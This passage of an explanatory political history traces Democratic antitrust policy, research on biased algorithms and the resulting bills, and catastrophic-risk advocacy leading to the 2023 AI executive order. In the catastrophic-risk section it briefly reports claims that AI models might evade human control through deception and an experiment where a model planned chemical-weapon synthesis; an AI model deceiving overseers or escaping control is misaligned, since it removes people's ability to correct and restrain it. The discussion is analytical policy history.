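The evidence on wages was more useful to Democrats. The Nation (2023) describes how scholars linked slow wage growth to "monopsony", in which workers have too few possible employers to demand better pay. This link gave unions and workers a stake in antitrust, which had mostly concerned lawyers. The size of monopsony's effect on wages varies greatly between places and occupations.

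Warren later extended the argument to inflation. In a speech (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023), she cited an estimate that higher profit margins explained about 40 percent of the rise in prices since mid-2020. The estimate shows where the money from higher prices went, but it does not show that monopoly caused the increase. Firms in competitive industries also earn more when goods are scarce, and concentration had hardly changed in those two years.

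### The break with New America

In June 2017 Lynn published a statement praising the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion. New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Academic Dismissed From Think Tank After Criticizing Megadonor Google*. Schmidt had chaired the think tank until 2016. Days after the statement, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave.

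The two sides disagree about why New America expelled Lynn's programme. Sarah Miller, one of Lynn's colleagues, told Axios that Slaughter had passed on a message from Schmidt. Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's refusal to meet the organisation's standards of openness and collegiality. She pointed out that Google had known the programme's views for years. But Hackett (2017), in *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*, quotes an email in which Slaughter accused Lynn of "imperiling the institution as a whole", which is hard to explain unless she was worried about donors. She may have acted without a request from Google, because a think tank's president can anticipate what a large donor will dislike.

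The dispute gave Lynn publicity that years of articles had not. Open Markets became an independent institute. Demand for its advice grew in 2018 after the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had improperly obtained data on more than 50 million Facebook users. Open Markets staff met aides to Warren, Bernie Sanders, Cory Booker and Klobuchar, all of whom ran for president. In 2020 Miller founded the American Economic Liberties Project, which focuses on campaigning and policy.

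New donors replaced Google, and some of them had also made their money in technology. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, supported anti-monopoly groups through the Omidyar Network. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, consulted Lynn and Khan before calling for the company's break-up in the *New York Times*. The Economic Security Project, which he co-founded, started a $10 million anti-monopoly fund in 2019. None of these groups had a mass membership or could threaten a Democrat with a primary challenge, which counts against the theory that parties adopt what powerful groups demand. The case fits better with Noel's account, in which writers develop a set of ideas that politicians later adopt.

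### The authors take office

In her 2016 speech, Warren told the Open Markets audience that "personnel is policy". In 2019 Khan became a lawyer for the Democrats on the House antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. The Democratic staff's October 2020 report recommended that Congress stop dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them and from favouring their own products, and that it presume the platforms' acquisitions illegal.

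The report also recommended that Congress abolish the need to prove recoupment in predatory pricing cases. Neither Warren's speech nor "A Better Deal" had included this proposal. This technical point was central to Khan's article, and Khan worked on the report as a committee aide. The recommendation is the best evidence that the article shaped an official Democratic text.

In June 2021 the Senate confirmed Khan to the FTC by 69 votes to 28, with support from many Republicans, and President Biden made her its chair the same day. Tim Wu, a law professor who had made a similar case against Bork in his book *The Curse of Bigness*, was already advising the White House on competition. Jonathan Kanter, a lawyer who had represented Google's rivals, took over the Justice Department's antitrust division in November.

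In July 2021 Biden signed an executive order on competition that Wu had helped write. It contained 72 initiatives for more than a dozen agencies. Most were unrelated to technology platforms, such as making hearing aids cheaper, making airline fees clearer and limiting contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor. A president cannot simply command an independent agency such as the FTC, so the order "encouraged" it to act. Khan, who led the agency, already wanted to do so. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued new merger guidelines that again treated a large market share as a warning sign in itself.

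Appointments let a small group put its ideas into practice without getting each one through Congress. But officials who have published their views are easy to accuse of prejudging a case. In 2021 Amazon and Facebook both asked Khan to stay out of matters involving them, citing her earlier work. She refused, and a judge later rejected Facebook's objection. Courts and later administrations can also undo policies that Congress has not written into law. A federal judge struck down the FTC's ban on non-compete contracts in 2024, and President Trump revoked the competition order in August 2025.

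### Bills without a vote

The subcommittee's members turned the House report into a set of bills in June 2021. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have let the government make them sell businesses that created a conflict of interest. The main platform bills left out the report's proposed change to predatory pricing law, which drew on the article's most original legal argument.

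The House Judiciary Committee approved the bills, but the conflicts-of-interest bill passed by only 21 to 20. Zoe Lofgren and other Democrats from California, where Apple, Google and Facebook are based, were among the opponents. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version of the self-preferencing bill by 16 to 6. Every Democrat on the committee supported it, but California's senators complained that it singled out a few companies in their state.

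Neither chamber's leaders brought the main platform bills to the floor. Chuck Schumer, the Senate leader, doubted that the bills had 60 votes, while Klobuchar, the main sponsor, believed they did. Four Democratic senators wanted changes so that platforms could not be sued for removing hate speech. Technology companies also advertised heavily against the bills, and Silicon Valley was a major source of money for the party, as The Fiscal Times had warned in 2017. Without a recorded vote, nobody can tell how many Democrats objected to the contents and how many wanted to avoid a fight with donors. In December 2022, Congress passed two smaller measures, which raised the fees for reviewing large mergers and helped state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they chose.

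By 2022, most Democratic officials had committed to stronger antitrust enforcement, but not to breaking up technology companies.

### Google, Meta and Amazon in court

Because Congress had not changed the law, the government's lawyers had to win under the precedents that Khan had criticised.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Justice Department, October 2020 | Illegal monopoly (2024); no break-up (2025) | Both sides appealing |
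| Google, advertising tools | Justice Department, January 2023 | Illegal monopoly (2025); no break-up (2026) | Government may appeal |
| Meta, purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | FTC, December 2020 | Meta won (2025) | FTC appealing |
| Amazon, online retail | FTC and states, September 2023 | None yet | Trial due in March 2027 |

The Trump administration filed the first Google case and the Meta case before Khan took office, and Trump's second administration continued all four. In August 2026 the FTC and a bipartisan group of 22 states filed another suit, alleging that Amazon overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Republicans have therefore shared Democrats' distrust of large technology firms, though many came to it through complaints that the platforms censored conservatives.

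Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has failed in all three of its attempts to break up a major technology company. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to open up its tools to competitors but declined to make it sell them. Sandeep Vaheesan of Open Markets, which filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that such remedies do not match the offences. In the search case, the government is asking the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that it won its customers by having the better product, which antitrust law allows.

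The Meta case depended on which companies count as competitors. The FTC described a market for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta had few rivals. The judge thought Meta also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and on that definition it had no monopoly. The FTC wants the appeals court to reinstate the case. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta as saying on appeal that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of what users see in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram.

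Khan's claim about Amazon changed considerably between her article and the FTC's complaint. In the article, she warned that low prices could conceal a monopoly. The complaint, filed while she led the FTC, alleges that Amazon keeps prices high by punishing merchants who sell for less elsewhere and by pressing them to pay for its delivery service. Bork's followers could accept that theory of harm, even if they doubted the facts. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the trial date as 29 March 2027. Merchants complain that Amazon's fees and policies have got worse since the FTC sued, according to *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026).

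Warren returned to Open Markets in June 2026, ten years after her first speech there. She said competition now "barely registers a heartbeat" and wanted enforcers to use antitrust law on AI companies as well. Some anti-monopoly advocates prefer this approach to warnings of human extinction, which they consider a distraction from corporate power. *Warren Calls on Congress and Antitrust Enforcers to Take on Corporate Power* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) records that she also blamed both parties for nominating judges who do not follow the antitrust laws. Democratic presidents had appointed all three judges who ruled on Google and Meta. A future Democratic president could again appoint enforcers who share Khan's views, but unless Congress changes the law, they will have to argue under the same precedents.

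## Research on biased algorithms and the first Democratic AI bills

Discrimination by algorithms was the first AI risk that Democrats took up. In April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, two Democratic senators and a Democratic representative introduced a bill to make companies check their automated systems for bias. Democratic officials have pursued that aim since then through bills, White House guidance and agency policy. But Congress has never passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado, the first state to pass one, replaced it with a weaker law before the original took effect.

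### What the two best-known studies found

By 2017 several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three of these products. In two existing sets of test photographs, 80 and 86 percent of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The error rates were:

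| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would have missed the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the sample but at least 61 percent of each product's errors. Because the African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of good quality and varied most in skin type. They found the same pattern. They suggested that the companies' training data contained too few faces like those the software got wrong, but they had no access to that data to check.

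These results describe products as they were in 2017. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2 percent for Microsoft, 4 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31 percent for the same group. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate showed hardly any difference.

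The other study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients with complex illnesses for extra care. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs without using race, but the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care. Suppose two people have the same three chronic diseases, but one lives far from a clinic and has bills of $5,000 a year, while the other has bills of $10,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first as half as needy, so a larger dataset would not have fixed the flaw.

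Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent.

### From research to a bill

The campaign against biased algorithms predated both studies. A coalition of civil rights groups had published principles on "big data" in 2014. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. *Gender Shades* added evidence of large error rates in products from well-known companies. The New York Times ran the story under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although the researchers had tested software that guessed a person's sex, not software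 that identified people. Buolamwini and Gebru had written that further work was needed to see whether the gaps appeared in other tasks.

Buolamwini had already founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which brought the findings to the public through talks, films and art. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The result gave legislators a personal reason to pay attention, although Amazon objected that the ACLU had used too low a confidence setting.

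In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments", in which a public agency would study a system's likely effects before using it, much as builders study effects on the environment. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped fund both AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League. Some of the critics also worked in the industry. Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft when *Gender Shades* appeared, and AI Now's founders worked at Microsoft and Google.

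Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. The bill would have directed the FTC to require companies to assess high-risk automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to correct the problems they found. It covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people, and let them keep the results private. Versions introduced in 2022, 2023 and 2025 added reports to the FTC and a public register. No version got a floor vote.

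Some of the research and testimony came too late to influence the bill. Buolamwini testified to two House committees in May and June 2019, after the bill appeared. The health-care study came out in October and prompted Booker and Wyden to write to regulators and insurers that December. *Gender Shades* and AI Now's plan were early enough to have influenced the bill, but the sponsors could also have taken the idea of impact assessments from European data protection law, which already required them for some automated processing. The sponsors also pointed to recent news, including a federal complaint about Facebook's housing advertisements and a report that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down women.

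### Why the claim suited Democrats

Civil rights organisations had belonged to the Democratic coalition since the 1960s. Adopting their new demand was coalition maintenance, in Karol's terms.

These organisations could also describe algorithmic bias in existing legal terms. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1971, US employment law has recognised "disparate impact": a hiring practice can be illegal if it screens out one group disproportionately and the employer cannot justify it, even if nobody intended to discriminate. As a rule of thumb under federal guidelines, regulators suspect disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. A lawyer can apply this test to a screening program without knowing how the program works. If it passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants, for example, the ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold.

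The research claim changed to fit the vocabulary of discrimination law. *Gender Shades* had measured how often software mislabelled faces, which no employment or housing law forbids. The bills, however, dealt with jobs, loans, housing and health care, where discrimination law already applied. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) later defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", which closely follows the traditional legal categories.

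### How far adoption had gone by 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, examined more than 1,700 state legislators' votes in 32 roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. They estimate that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting for bills that protected consumers, including from discrimination, compared with 84 percent for a Republican. AI votes overall initially divided the parties less than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 they were more divisive than average.

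The near-unanimity is partly due to the study's method, since most of the roll calls were on final passage and leaders seldom hold a final vote they expect to lose. Only 27 of the 181 AI bills in the study became law. Parinandi and colleagues found a statistically weak link between full Democratic control of a state and adopting AI laws, and no link between such control and introducing AI bills.

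Federal officials adopted the language of AI ethics well before they adopted policies to match. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020, nearly all from the executive branch. Ethics came up in 57 but was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation led in 40. Fairness or bias appeared in 41, yet fairness, human rights, inequality, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16 percent of the problems mentioned. Scandals such as wrongful arrests hardly appeared. Many documents described public trust as a way to get people to use AI. The most common solutions were cooperation with industry, research funding, better access to data and training.

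Schiff suggests that officials accepted problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, more readily than calls to reduce inequality. One researcher did all the coding, and the study covers Obama's last year and Trump's first term, so it provides a baseline for judging what Democrats did from 2021 rather than a measure of their commitment.

### The AI Bill of Rights and the federal agencies

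In October 2022 the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It listed five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It gave examples of discrimination in facial recognition, hiring software and health-care algorithms. By then some of the researchers had joined the government. Rashida Richardson, who had directed policy research at AI Now, worked in the science office, and AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker advised Lina Khan at the FTC.

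The blueprint was not legally binding. Two Republican House committee chairs, Frank Lucas and James Comer, complained that it sent conflicting signals, because Congress had already asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology for a voluntary framework on AI risks. Federal agencies backed parts of the blueprint with guidance and requirements. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission explained in 2023 how disparate impact and the four-fifths rule apply to hiring software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm made the decision. In March 2024, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the White House budget office required federal agencies to test AI systems that affect people's rights.

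Most of this was guidance, which a new administration can withdraw without Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The employment commission took down its AI guidance in January 2025, and by May the budget office had replaced its rules and the consumer bureau had withdrawn its advice to lenders. In April 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. Private plaintiffs can still use the doctrine, and in May 2025 a federal judge let older job applicants pursue a collective case against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers.

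### Why Congress passed no broad law

One objection to the bills was that nobody had first checked where existing law fell short. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, made this argument when it asked Colorado's governor to veto that state's bill. Supporters replied that rejected applicants often cannot use existing law because they do not know that software made the decision or how it treated other applicants.

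Another objection was that the Algorithmic Accountability Act held software to a higher standard than people, who also discriminate. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the health-care study, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. That is a good reason to use software where it improves on human judgement, but someone has to test it to find out whether it does.

An unbiased system is also hard to define, because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a risk score flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups of 100, and 80 percent of those it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend, and the score flags 40 of them plus 10 of the 50 who will not. In the second, 20 will reoffend, and it flags 16 of them plus 4 of the 80 who will not. The score is equally accurate by two measures, yet it wrongly flags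 20 percent of the people who will not reoffend in the first group and 5 percent in the second. The makers of COMPAS made much the same point in their reply to ProPublica. The Algorithmic Accountability Act called for assessments instead of a numerical standard, so its sponsors did not have to choose between measures. That made the bill easier to defend but left companies unsure what would count as a pass.

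Congress came closest to regulating biased algorithms with a privacy bill. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess their algorithms. Republicans supported it because it would also have given businesses a single national privacy standard. Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not bring it to the floor because Californians feared it would override their state's stronger law. The Democrat who chaired the Senate's commerce committee also thought its enforcement was too weak. Republicans then won the House. When negotiators revived the bill in 2024, they cut the civil rights and algorithm sections to satisfy Republican leaders. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and the committee cancelled its vote.

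The groups could stop Democrats from accepting a bill without their provisions, but they could not get those provisions past Republicans. Democrats also bear some responsibility, because they controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022 and spent their time on other laws.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's Democrats went further in May 2024. Their law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the bill passed the House by 41 to 22, with about six Democrats against, and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it but told legislators he was worried about its effect on a growing industry (The Colorado Sun, 2024). He also objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of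 intent. Disparate impact law has done the same to employers since 1971, so he was disagreeing with an established part of civil rights law as much as with a new rule for AI.

The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law. The state's attorney general joined xAI in asking for a pause, and the court suspended enforcement of the law and of any replacement passed that session. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed both chambers by large majorities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the changes.

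| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems | Tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None, though other discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
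| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law kept the rights to notice and explanation but dropped the duty to look for bias. A rejected applicant can learn that software played a part, but may be unable to tell whether it rejects Black applicants more often. Republicans found this version much easier to support, as the research on partisan triggers would predict when disclosure replaces binding duties. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic sponsor of both laws, said "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

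Debate then turned to the attorney general's draft rules, which presume that a tool influenced a decision if the person deciding saw its output and reached the same result. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a recruiter who judges an application independently and happens to agree with the software would trigger the presumption. That is true, but a company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which only the company has. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve more months to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, told the hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the replacement's effective date in *A view from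 DC*.

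## Catastrophic-risk research, donor-funded fellowships and the 2023 executive order

Civil rights organisations already belonged to the Democratic Party and brought the discrimination claims into it. The researchers who warned that AI could help people build weapons, or could escape human control, had no comparable ally among Democrats in 2023. They had a few wealthy donors, several think tanks and technically trained people who wanted to work in government. In October of that year, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest AI models to the government. Researchers had suggested the order's numerical threshold in a white paper that July.

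### The claims and the evidence in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues, gives four examples of capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to regulate. Such a model might produce disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, evade human control through deception, or help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons. The authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought penalties imposed after harm had occurred would come too late, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly and copies of a model can spread quickly.

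They acknowledged that little of this had been shown. No general-purpose model yet seemed capable enough to be dangerous, and nobody could reliably predict which future model would be. Their evidence on weapons included an experiment in which a drug-discovery program, set to look for toxic molecules, produced more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. But their definition of frontier AI excluded specialised programs of that kind, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. In another experiment, researchers gave a language model access to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and reported that in some cases it would plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

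The case that people could lose control of AI rested mostly on argument. Anderljung and colleagues thought it was unclear whether AI systems would come to deceive their users, but rash to dismiss the possibility. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that his research over the previous decade had been about how people could keep power over systems that would eventually be "more powerful than us". In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he added that the question was not purely technological.

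Some of the caution in the research was missing from testimony to Congress. Jeff Alstott was a senior scientist at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he told senators in September that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. His three-page statement cited no study for this, and "assisting" could mean anything from repeating textbook information to solving a problem that an expert could not.

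Public letters made the same claims in fewer words. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

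The May statement contained no evidence and proposed no policy. Its signatures showed that many of the people who built and studied AI took the danger seriously. That gave legislators a good reason to hold hearings, but no measure of how large the danger was. Some signatories also ran companies that stood to gain if people believed their products were powerful enough to be this dangerous.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

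Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided much of the money for this work. The organization, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported all the grants below except the last, which was reported in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

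| Date | Recipient | Amount | Recipient's work, or purpose of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | AI safety research |
| By 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55 million | Launch of a think tank at Georgetown University |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | First group of fellows |
| Late 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Organised the extinction statement |
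| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| 2023 | Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | From Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation |

The same few people moved between these organisations and the government. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became RAND's chief executive. Alstott had worked with him in the White House. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, came from CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 Matheny also joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic. More AI think tanks opened in Washington that year, and *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most had links to effective altruism.

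RAND told Politico that its rules stop funders from influencing its conclusions, and CSET said it had full discretion over its research and recommendations. Neither addressed how funding affects the choice of subject. A donor who pays for research on AI catastrophe will get more of it, even if researchers are free to reach any conclusion.

### How a funded fellowship works

A fellow works in a government office while an outside organisation pays the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, and the specialists usually stay on their employer's payroll. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the case of Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher whom Matheny brought into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits,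 and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, although nearly all of CSET's own money came from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts in this way.

Horizon pays its fellows itself, so a congressional office gets an extra aide at no cost, which is a pure legislative subsidy. Both newspapers say that the 1970 act covers fellows in Congress too, but the act deals mainly with federal agencies.

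By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for the three senators who were helping the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Others worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for two congressional committees and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help to draft legislation and educate members and colleagues. At least two fellows sat in on Schumer's closed forum on AI that September, where senators met technology executives and researchers. Offices often hire fellows permanently when the fellowship ends, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

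Outsiders can rarely tell what a fellow contributed. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, only that Blumenthal made his own decisions. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. These answers are plausible, but a junior aide who makes no policy decisions can still have a lot of influence by choosing which experts the office calls.

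### From a suggested number to a reporting duty

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and the total roughly measures the resources used. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold is a total, although ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* described it as a number of calculations per second.

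In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, but said they had no definite recommendation. They liked the simplicity of a computation threshold. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Reaching 10^26 operations would cost an estimated $100 million in computing, so the threshold would also not affect universities and small companies. But better methods get more capability out of the same computation, so the threshold would probably have to fall over time.

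In September, Alstott proposed the same number to the Senate as a possible threshold for security rules. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. The reporting duty is in section 4.2.

| | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | Alstott's testimony, September | Executive order, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, as an example | More than 10^26, as an option | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
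| Security | State-of-the-art measures | Required, to prevent theft | Companies report what they do |
| Safety tests | Risk assessments and outside experts | Independent assessment before, during and after training | Companies report any results |
| Power to stop a release | Licensing, as an option | Government could hold back unsafe models | None |

The order kept the computing threshold but reduced the duties attached to it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that the reports would still push companies to secure and test their models, because none would want to look irresponsible to a regulator. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, as Alstott had proposed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that it required reports on foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model, too.

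The order's duties were weaker partly because a president can't pass laws without Congress. Lawfare notes that section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. A licensing system would almost certainly have needed a new law.

RAND had been working on the subject for months. Matheny's *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) had suggested in March that senators consider tracking where AI hardware went and what people used it for. In April, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic group that also paid for anti-monopoly work. He said about 40 congressional aides from both parties had seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

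The best account of RAND's part in the order is a 2024 letter from a hostile source, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The letter recounts a December 2023 Politico report that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had told staff, days before the signing, that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action.

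Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six of Alstott's proposals, which is an overstatement. Alstott wanted security rules, independent assessments and a way to hold back unsafe models, but section 4.2 required only reports. The matching number does not prove that RAND supplied it. The figure, 10^26, had appeared in the white paper in July and was the first power of ten above any existing model, so several people could have chosen it independently. The lower biological threshold does not appear in Alstott's testimony. The drafts are much stronger evidence, but they are not public.

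The White House also had its own reasons to act. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, describes him meeting the technology critic Tristan Harris in the spring of 2023 and wondering whether people were worried enough. So RAND seems to have supplied text to officials who already wanted an order, much as Open Markets had supplied arguments to Elizabeth Warren.

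### What the duty achieved, and its revocation

By July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above 10^26. In April 2025, three months after the order ended, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above the threshold at two. The order also covered planned training, so the government may have received reports that the public never saw.

Critics called the number arbitrary. Sara Hooker, who led the research nonprofit of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds to measure risk. The white paper had listed Hooker among its 24 authors, with a note that being listed did not imply agreement with all of it. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. A duty to report would not have stopped anyone from building that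 model, though his objection is fair against a ban or a strict licence.

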